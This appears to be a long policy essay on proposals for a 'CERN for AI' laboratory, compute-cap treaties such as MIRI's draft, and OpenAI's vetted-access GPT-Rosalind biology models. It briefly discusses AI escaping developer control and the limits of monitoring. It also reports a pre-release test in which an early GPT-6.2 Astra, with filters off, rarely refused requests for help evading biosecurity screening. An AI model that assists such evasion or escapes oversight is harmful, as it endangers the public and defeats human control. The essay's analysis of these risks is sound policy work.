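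The founders would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Canada and Switzerland. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and be limited to basic research and products that run in the cloud. CERN has similar tiers, with associate members and observers below full members. The board could suspend or expel a country that shared technology without permission.

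Switzerland's place is in some doubt, even though it hosts much of CERN. Non-EU countries usually join a Joint Undertaking through an EU research programme. The EU excluded Switzerland from full participation in Horizon Europe in 2021, after the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty. The two sides signed an agreement to restore it only in November 2025. A new research programme begins in 2028, so Swiss participation will again depend on relations with the EU. A laboratory that had expensive equipment in Zurich or relied on Swiss money could lose a founding member over a dispute about trade or migration.

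#### Security and access

The blueprint divides research into two security tiers. Lower-tier projects could take place at universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier projects would deal with dual-use knowledge, such as methods for finding weaknesses in software, and would almost always stay with in-house teams at a secure central site. This would protect sensitive work without placing all biology research under the secrecy of MAGIC.

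Access to finished models would pass through three stages as they became more capable:

| Stage | Who holds the weights | How a medical researcher would use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Downloads it and runs it on a hospital's computers |
| Licensing | Approved companies, which help fund the research | Buys a service from one of the companies |
| Hosted use | The laboratory only | Sends questions to the laboratory's computers |

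Petropoulos and colleagues would move to a stricter stage when a model became too risky for the current one, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They expect to license most models that are too dangerous to give away, and to host models only in extreme cases. Companies could therefore earn money by building products on public research. They could also pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.

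Hosted use would let researchers ask follow-up questions, which MAGIC's reports would not. The laboratory could also record what people asked and cut off anyone who misused the model. But the blueprint does not say who would qualify as a medical user or how a hospital would keep its patients' data private from the laboratory. It also does not reserve any capacity for academics, who would have to bid against companies.

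### What the EU has built

In November 2025, the European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) at a summit in Copenhagen. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing power, data, people and research money in other organisations instead of running a large laboratory. StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială* reports that its pilot phase has €107 million from Horizon Europe. Of this, €75 million goes to research and doctoral networks that train and attract scientists.

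Another €600 million from Horizon Europe is meant to buy researchers time on the "AI Gigafactories", much larger computing centres that the EU plans to build with private investors. RAISE will also work with EuroHPC to give EU-funded projects priority, according to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025). The two sums total about 2 percent of the blueprint's budget.

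| | CERN | The 2025 blueprint | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | EU Joint Undertaking | Commission programme |
| Money | More than 1 billion Swiss francs a year | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million pilot, plus €600 million for computing time |
| Main equipment | Its own accelerators | Its own data centres | Time on computers that others run |
| What scientists get | Experiments, data and publications | Grants and models, with stricter access as risk grows | Grants, computing time and donated tools |

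In October 2026, at a second summit in Dublin, the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the drug company Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Most of the help is in kind, such as software licences, computing capacity, training or access to models. Donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year. The Commission also opened three websites, the RAISE Hub, Forum and Observatory, to bring information and researchers together.

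The individual pledges are small. Google is offering up to 200 researchers access to scientific tools such as AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, along with $3 million in cloud credits, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. If 200 people share the credits equally, each gets $15,000. The scientific publisher Frontiers promises to prepare 1,000 research datasets for use with AI and to award 100 publication grants over 12 months. It values these services, which are its own, at more than €1.6 million in *Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support* (2026). The pledge also includes early access to a new Frontiers product, which makes the donation hard to separate from marketing.

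Under the Google pledge, Google supplies the tools but the Commission chooses the researchers. This arrangement would be worth copying in an exempt institution, because it would prevent a company or laboratory that owns a powerful model from favouring its friends or shutting out its critics.

Critics think Europe is doing far too little. The commentator in Science|Business accuses the Commission of borrowing CERN's prestige for much weaker initiatives, and contrasts them with the binding treaty that allowed CERN to grow. The Centre for Future Generations made a similar complaint about the Commission's plans in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, called the EU's AI budgets "featherweight" in an open letter. According to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in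 the next budget* (2026), they want a dedicated sum in the EU's 2028–2034 budget and a group of independent, science-led AI institutes. The Commission also hopes to expand RAISE in that budget, which governments were still negotiating when the letter appeared.

These critics are right that RAISE cannot compete with the American companies, but whether this matters depends on the goal. A small grant can be a real help to a biologist who needs AlphaFold and some computing time, and RAISE adds almost nothing to the risks that a cap is meant to reduce. However, she still depends on what the donors choose to offer. If a promising line of research requires a model that no company will share, RAISE has no model of its own to give her.

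### CERN's own AI model

CERN itself is building an AI model for its own field, but the project has little in common with the "CERN for AI" frontier laboratory. On 15 October 2026, CERN announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral to develop Flare, a "Large Physics Model". CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the model would learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. The Commission counts the project as part of RAISE.

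When particles collide, the detectors record many electrical signals, and software works out which particles produced them. This currently takes a chain of specialised algorithms, each passing its result to the next. According to Business Today's *Unlocking universe secrets*, Flare could learn the whole chain at once, flag unusual events and help physicists design new detectors. CERN needs better tools soon because it expects a collider upgrade around 2030 to produce ten times as many collisions.

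The developers will start with simulations because they know exactly which particles a simulated collision contains and can mark the model's answers right or wrong. But KultureGeek's *CERN et Mistral préparent Flare* points out that a model can pick up the simulation's errors, or miss a real event unlike anything in its training data. A missed event could be the discovery physicists are looking for. They will have to test Flare against algorithms they have improved for years.

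Flare fits Aguirre's description of Tool AI, since it would do a narrow job under the direction of scientists, but it could still exceed a low cap. As a common rule of thumb, the FLOP needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers split their data. If CERN used 10 billion collisions and each took 1,000 tokens, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit the model to about 17 billion weights. CERN and Mistral have not announced a size, so this is an illustration. It suggests that a cap as low as MAGIC's might restrict particle physics, while Aguirre's would allow a thousand times as much training compute.

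Even this project leaves some questions about openness unanswered. CERN says the whole physics community should benefit, but the partners have signed only a statement of intent and have published no budget, timetable or licence for the weights. Mistral gains access to one of the largest scientific datasets in the world. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticised companies that keep the advantages of frontier models to themselves, so physicists can reasonably expect him to share the benefits of this project.

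### Adding a cap to the blueprint

Without a cap, the laboratory in the blueprint would be another frontier developer. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to strengthen Europe's economy from the start and eventually be able to advance the world's most capable AI systems. They hope its safety rules would set an example for companies. That might happen, and better research on reliability would help everyone. But they also urge Europe to hurry because it is falling behind the United States and China, and a cap is meant to stop that kind of racing.

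*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should push for an international inspection agency first. It would support a joint laboratory as part of a credible pause that brought Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into a single project, but considers this unlikely. It also argues that political agreement has to come before the technical work, as it did with the treaties that protect the ozone layer.

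There is a practical reason to agree on the cap before opening the laboratory. A laboratory that opened first would already have customers, debts and hundreds of thousands of chips when governments decided whether it deserved an exemption. The Centre for Future Generations has also suggested a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. This is harmless in a competitive market, but under a cap the shareholders would be the only lawful sellers of the strongest AI, and would profit from keeping the cap low and prices high. An exempt laboratory should therefore not pay dividends, and somebody other than its shareholders should set the terms for hospitals and universities.

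The three stages of access would also have to change, with hosted use, which the blueprint keeps for extreme cases, becoming the normal arrangement for every model above the cap. If the laboratory published the weights of such a model, the cap would achieve very little. Licensing would be almost as bad, because each licensed company would become another exempt institution and another target for thieves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that private companies may be unable, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A public laboratory could get that help, but would lose much of the benefit once it had sent copies to a dozen firms.

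CERN's tradition of publishing everything is harder to preserve. The laboratory could publish medical findings and narrow tools after checking them for dual use, but publishing more efficient training methods would weaken the cap by making models below it more capable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* identifies the same tension in its proposal for a joint frontier laboratory, which has to build systems powerful enough to be worthwhile while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. The blueprint's upper security tier could contain the research on training efficiency, but under a low cap much of the laboratory's work on AI itself would probably end up there.

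Membership would be an even bigger obstacle. China and the United States are unlikely to stop their own companies from training large models so that a European laboratory can continue to do so. Opening the laboratory to both would remove this objection, but the blueprint limits full membership to trusted allies to keep sensitive technology from rivals. The tiers could help a little, since a country might accept hosted access without receiving the weights. But it would still want a say in what the laboratory built and a guarantee that nobody could cut off its access during a dispute.

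Europe could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its laboratory below the cap, where it would need no exemption and could publish far more of its work. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, and subject to his licensing rules, the laboratory could lawfully train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4 and run many smaller scientific projects. This option is much less attractive under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a €25 billion machine would reach the limit in about an hour. The laboratory would then have to train many small models or ask for an exemption.

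## The MIRI draft treaty: a cap with no exempt laboratory

The most detailed draft of a compute cap gives no laboratory a standing exemption. The governance team of MIRI, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published the fifteen-article draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP for everyone, including governments and international bodies. Scientists and doctors could keep using older models and could ask permission to train a particular system above the cap.

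Scher and colleagues wrote the draft to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. The ban would last until people can build one safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues rejected joint laboratories such as MAGIC. They argue that an international body would not know how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, because nobody yet does.

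### How the ban would work

Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report it in advance, with all its code and data, and get written approval at the site from both US and Chinese inspectors. The run could use only approved techniques. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could examine the unfinished model and stop the run if it showed worrying abilities. The agency would test models but not build them. It would answer to an Executive Council that at first consisted of the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions.

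These rules would cover hospitals as well as companies. Since a hospital's training data may include patient records, inspectors would see the data only under supervision and could not take anything away, and the site would log their access.

The ban depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a registered facility open to inspection. A university could still own its chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small laboratory would struggle to break the cap with its own equipment. However, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of this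 size reliably.

Inspectors inside the registered facilities would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared jobs to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If they could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains a model above the limits without the agency's permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike on the data centre.

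### What science and medicine could do under the draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits and encourages research on particular applications of AI, including diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips. It will sometimes be hard to tell which kind of research a project is. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, began in 2017 as a method for machine translation, which would have looked like a narrow application at the time. A scientist in doubt could ask the agency for a ruling.

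The draft would also let the agency authorise "carveouts" from the cap itself for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A project with a carveout could train above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or expect routine approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI describes these runs as specialised and gives "narrow safety or medical purposes" as examples.

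Unlike MAGIC, the draft would let a group of hospitals apply for permission directly, and the hospitals would control access to the model they trained. They could afford the training run, since MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs around $1 million.

Biologists might need the exception soon. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale reported training ESM3, a protein-design model, with about 1.07×10^24 FLOP. Training Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took about twice the compute the cap allows. Neither model is close to a general intelligence, but anyone training a successor of the same size would need a permit.

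Models like these also expose a gap in the draft. It judges research by whether the work advances general cognitive abilities, which makes sense in a treaty against superintelligence but does little about misuse. A protein model could pass that test and still help someone design a toxin. Evo 2's developers worried about misuse and left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

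The agency's director could refuse a permit for a dangerous biology model, but the draft gives no criteria for the decision. It also doesn't define medical technology, limit the size of an authorised run or set a deadline for the director's answer. The United States or China could veto a cancer project in a third country for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, and these would be among the most important details for a medical researcher.

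### A joint project as a condition for ending the ban

Scher and colleagues mention a shared laboratory only among the conditions that governments might set before lifting the restrictions. Research on alignment would need a record of success over several years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. The last condition is a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

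The joint project would therefore open near the end of the process, whereas MAGIC begins with one. This difference reflects a disagreement about how safety research makes progress. Hausenloy and colleagues expect researchers in a secure laboratory to learn how to build safe systems by building them slowly. Under MIRI's draft, researchers would mostly have to learn from older models and small new ones.

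Scher and colleagues also distrust having early advanced AI do the safety research, because a weak system may fail to solve the problem and a stronger one may already be dangerous. If researchers cannot learn enough from small models, the ban could last a very long time, since the evidence needed to lift it might come only from systems that it forbids. Permits for safety evaluations would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

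### The argument against exempting anyone

Miotti's 2023 treaty text also left out the exempt laboratory, and one commenter who welcomed the omission argued against any exemption. The commenter reasoned that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AI safely beyond some level of capability, and that this is true whoever builds it. If a system could escape from OpenAI, it could also escape from an army or an international organisation, whatever the security.

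Exempting a single institution does not make sense whether the cap is low or high. If the cap is so low that everyone can be sure it is safe to cross, every country will want to cross it for its own important projects, and there is no good reason to stop them. If the cap is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the same risk applies to the exempt laboratory.

The commenter added that people can accept that nobody may go further, even to cure cancer, if the alternative is that everyone dies. They are much less likely, the commenter argued, to accept that a technology is too dangerous for them but not for a supposedly more responsible group.

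Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for this. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Two years later, the two governments agreed on the same limit for individual peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, so that neither could use them to learn more about weapons than the first treaty allowed.

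The argument is weakest where it treats training as either safe or dangerous. Risk comes in degrees and depends partly on how many developers take it. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer working above the cap has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With ten developers, the chance of a catastrophe would be almost 10 percent in one year, while a single laboratory would take ten years to accumulate the same risk. A monopoly also has no competitors to rush it, so it could increase training compute in small steps and test each model before starting the next.

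These advantages are real for misuse and racing, but for loss of control they depend on how likely each developer is to lose control. If anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods is very likely to lose control of it, as MIRI believes, then going from ten developers to one mostly changes when that happens.

Small steps also help less if tests miss dangerous abilities. MIRI notes that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and that results may not carry over to real use. It compares developing AI under these conditions to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. A defender of the laboratory could answer that a driver who can see a few metres ahead may creep forward. The two sides disagree about whether tests on one model reliably warn of dangers in the next, and nobody has shown that they do. Tighter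 security makes theft harder, but it prevents loss of control only if it can also contain the model itself.

A better reply is that the cap includes a safety margin. MIRI set it far below the largest models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It did so partly because better methods will make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable. There may therefore be a range above the cap where training is still fairly safe, but where admitting everyone would use up the margin. A laboratory with its own higher limit could work in that range, as Bilge's draft treaty would allow. The argument against exemptions rules out a laboratory with no upper limit, but not necessarily this one.

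Even so, this laboratory might do little for medicine. Models trained at a similar scale already exist and would remain legal, so the laboratory would add only what new training at that scale could offer, such as more recent knowledge or a specialization in genomics. A permit for a single project could provide the same thing without a permanent institution.

A model's risk also depends on its purpose. A protein model slightly above 10^24 FLOP is much less likely to escape human control than a general agent trained with the same compute, and MIRI accepts this by allowing medical permits. These permits also avoid the complaint that one group is privileged, if the agency treats similar applications alike.

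### How long an above-cap model stays ahead

Any exemption gives only a temporary advantage, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a common estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer working at the cap could match a model trained with 500 times as much compute after about 5.7 years.

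The number of years is the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. The table applies this formula to the multiples for GPT-4 (20) and Grok 4 (500) under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The results are calculations rather than forecasts, and assume a steady rate of improvement and an unchanged cap.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to match a model at 20 times the cap | Time to match a model at 500 times the cap |
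|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

The rate is very uncertain. The threefold estimate comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, included the later phases of training, and found a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. This may be too high, since developers can tune newer models to the tests, which raises scores more than real ability. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who disputed the higher figure, agreed that threefold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different assumptions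 could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

On these figures, an exempt institution with a model like Grok 4 would keep its lead for one and a half to six years. After that, both hospitals and people with bad intentions could get a similar model from an ordinary developer, and the institution would have to train a stronger model to remain useful. An exemption that starts with one fairly safe model would therefore create pressure to approve riskier ones.

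Governments could lower the cap to keep pace. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise it regularly, using capability tests to see how much compute a given level of performance now takes. MIRI's draft lets the agency's director change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

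Lowering the cap cannot go on for long, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in just over four years to hold capability steady. The smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

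They therefore want to slow the research itself. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress, since a single discovery can match several years of it. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute still.

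Restricting research on algorithms may not be enough. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains may come from better training data, which MIRI expects its rules to limit only partly.

The cap might help by making new algorithmic discoveries harder. University of Chicago researchers found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Developers held below 10^24 FLOP might therefore make fewer of them. But an exempt laboratory would have enough compute for such discoveries, and any method that leaked would shorten the laboratory's exemption.

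### Using the models that already exist

An institution that only ran an existing model would avoid many of these objections. Training changes a model's weights, but running it (inference) does not, and MIRI's draft relies on this difference. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall them all. The draft would let people keep using these models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

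That is enough for a good deal of medical work. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a developer could train a model with 70 billion weights on about 240 billion more tokens, but would need the inspectors' approval to go beyond 24 billion. Even 24 billion tokens is several times the length of the English Wikipedia, and a hospital could use that much training to adapt a model to its own records and guidelines.

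Inspectors also have a way to tell training from running a model. Chips exchange much more data during training, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips can run a model but cannot easily train a large one. A project described on MIRI's blog was still investigating this method in July 2026.

The distinction has become less useful as developers spend more compute on running models. A model often gives better answers if its operator lets it reason for longer, so the same weights can become more capable without further training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this shift could undermine rules based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examines the problem for MIRI's limits. Aguirre's plan restricts how fast anyone may run a model, but MIRI's draft mentions speed limits mainly as a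 way for inspectors to tell permitted use from forbidden training.

Free use of existing models also depended on a judgement about the models of 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that these did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, so governments could mostly leave their use alone. But once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can largely automate AI research, they think governments must control its use as well. They admit that this would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after publication, and the permission for free use would cover every model trained before it took effect.

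By September 2026, the judgement already looked doubtful for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. This suggests that someone with unrestricted use of the model could do great damage without training anything, which a cap on training cannot prevent. The rating is OpenAI's own, however, and does not make Astra a superintelligence. If the treaty came into force now, Astra would count as an existing model and OpenAI could continue to run it.

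Governments would find the use of AI models harder to police than their training. A large training run is recognisable from the traffic between chips, but a question about making a virus more infectious can look much like one about a vaccine, even to someone who reads it. Some companies already screen requests for signs of weapons work, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete this screening is. Screening a hospital's requests could expose patients' details to the people doing it. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on a small private cluster without any screening.

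Allowing old models to stay in use would also create something close to exempt institutions. Companies that owned the strongest closed models when the treaty began would face no new rivals of that size. The draft gives outsiders no right to use those models, so a biologist who needed one would depend on the owner's terms. Even a treaty with no exempt laboratory therefore needs rules on who may use above-cap models and for what. In 2026 the companies were writing those rules themselves.

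## GPT-Rosalind: a life-science model open only to vetted users

OpenAI wrote a detailed set of such rules for GPT-Rosalind, a family of AI models for biology and drug discovery that it launched on 16 April 2026. Only organisations that OpenAI has approved may use it. Their scientists can question the model directly and follow up on its answers, which MAGIC would not allow, so GPT-Rosalind is a working example of the vetting that an exempt institution might need. OpenAI restricts the model to prevent misuse of its biological capabilities, not because a compute cap requires it.

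### From a US preview to worldwide access

At first, only US organisations with an enterprise contract could apply. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI expected the model to help most at the beginning of drug discovery, and argued that a better choice of biological target would improve every later step. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a target to US approval.

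On 29 May, OpenAI added a programme called Rosalind Biodefense for people who work against epidemics and biological weapons. The company argued in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should give these defenders an advantage. Selected government bodies can use the model for work such as planning outbreak responses. Outside developers, including academic, non-profit and small commercial teams, can also apply, and OpenAI pays for their access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

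One early partner is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that CEPI was using the model in its work to develop vaccines faster, including one against the Ebola strain then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. No licensed vaccine existed for that strain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was combining the model with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures. A British public laboratory also plans to use the programme.

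In June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which added biological training to its general model GPT-5.5. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) calls this a wider rollout, although applicants still had to pass a review. OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide in September and introduced published prices on 5 October. *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) lists them as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

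On 15 October, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan for US university laboratories. An approved laboratory receives up to 30 free accounts for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). University laboratories outside the US would need a commercial contract. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6.

### How an organisation qualifies

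OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a genuine life-science mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who gets access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the June model's tests and safeguards, adds that applicants outside government must pass business verification and compliance screening. These checks should catch front companies and applicants nobody could hold to account. Government bodies apply through a separate route, which covers only approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

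OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how organisations get access. Someone authorised to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the research and intended use. After the review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation. In the academic plan, the head of the laboratory applies. Approval does not cover the whole university, so a university email address alone does not give colleagues in other departments access.

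GPT-Rosalind has two levels of access. The lower level, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It provides the older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The higher level, Research, is for frontier biology. It requires a further review but can include GPT-Rosalind-6. An exempt institution could usefully copy this arrangement, because a hospital that wants help with genetic data should not have to qualify for sensitive virology work.

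Once OpenAI approves an organisation, that organisation does much of the vetting of individuals. It must limit the model to people with a legitimate need, train them, guard against insider threats and remove access from those who no longer need it. In enterprise accounts, OpenAI tells administrators to switch the model off for ordinary members and on for a selected group. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that a qualified person must also review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions.

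Leaving this to the customer is practical, since a university knows its staff better than OpenAI does, but it gives little protection against a respected scientist with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A scientist in that position would have been a strong applicant for a programme like this one.

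Customers may use the model only for internal work. A hospital's researchers could study a disease with it, but the hospital could not build it into a service for outside doctors or patients. The academic plan also excludes the application programming interface (API), which programmers use to connect a model to their own software. These limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the model, but they also mean most doctors will benefit only through approved laboratories' discoveries.

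### Monitoring and the loss of access

OpenAI uses automated monitors that can block dangerous answers in real time on its widely available models. It did not use this blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and described vetted access as the main safeguard. OpenAI checks for misuse afterwards, using automated classifiers, unusual account activity, information from the customer and sometimes a specialist's review. It looks for weapons work, cyberattacks, unauthorised users and activity that does not match the approved purpose.

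If OpenAI suspects a problem, it can ask for an explanation, monitor the customer more closely, narrow its access or revoke it. Besides misuse, OpenAI watches for unresolved security problems and significant changes in the project or its users. A laboratory that obtained access for cancer research could therefore face these measures if it moved to virology without asking.

Revoking a user's access cannot take back answers they have already read. When a user asks a dangerous question, the only immediate barrier is the model's training to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

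This barrier can largely disappear between versions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the outside filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. GPT-6 Astra had been more cautious under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

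Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have protected the public, but not an institution that had removed them for its scientists' convenience. Such an institution should get outsiders to test each new model without filters before any of its scientists use it.

Monitoring also conflicts with medical privacy. OpenAI concedes that its review depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information is available. A hospital that let OpenAI keep very little data would better protect its patients' privacy but make misuse harder to detect.

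Outsiders cannot judge how strict the vetting is in practice. Neither the June system card nor the help page gives the number of applicants refused or customers removed. The help page tells refused applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and describes no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

### What the model adds for scientists

OpenAI's evidence that the first GPT-Rosalind was better at biology than its general models was modest. On BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data, the model solved 75.1 percent of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 73.2 percent for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* notes that these were OpenAI's own tests. The model beat GPT-5.4 on only six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a broader test of research skills. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes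 needed to clone a gene.

A test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, was more impressive. The model had to predict the function of unpublished RNA sequences and design new ones, and OpenAI compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. It ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design. However, these figures use the best of ten attempts, and a scientist with a new problem would not know which attempt was best until she had checked them.

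The table shows results from later versions alongside BixBench.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench, April | 75.1% | 73.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Medicinal chemistry, June | 27.5% | 25.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Laboratory protocols, June | 63.2% | 55.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Medicinal chemistry, October | 49.6% | 28.9% (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |
| Genomic data analysis, October | 37.7% | 16.7% (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |
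| Tasks from practising scientists, October | 61.3% | 44.0% (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |

The October gains look much larger because OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-6 with the previous GPT-Rosalind, while the April and June figures compare the restricted model with a general one. The restricted model's advantage over general models in these tests was 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points.

OpenAI produced all these scores. In October it used the largest reasoning budget it had tested, and its genomics test had a different set-up from the product customers use. OpenAI also built LifeSciBench, the test of tasks from practising scientists, and had outside experts judge it. As Buntz notes, the comparison published in June left out Anthropic's Claude models. None of the tests measures whether a laboratory finds more drugs.

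#### More capability or fewer refusals

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI began selling to the public in September. Infobae reports that OpenAI added no further training data or tuning. The October improvements therefore came from general progress between GPT-5.5 and Astra, and ordinary Astra subscribers have access to the same underlying ability. Approved biologists mainly gain answers that Astra would refuse to give.

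On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. With refusals counted as wrong, Astra scored 63.3 percent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 percent. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 89 percent for Astra and 86 percent for GPT-Rosalind-6. The calculation is rough because OpenAI based the scores on the most common answer in 32 attempts, but it suggests that refusals account for the whole gap.

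The older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8 percent of the same questions, so customers who upgrade get a more capable model that refuses more often. OpenAI lets them keep using the older model for existing work.

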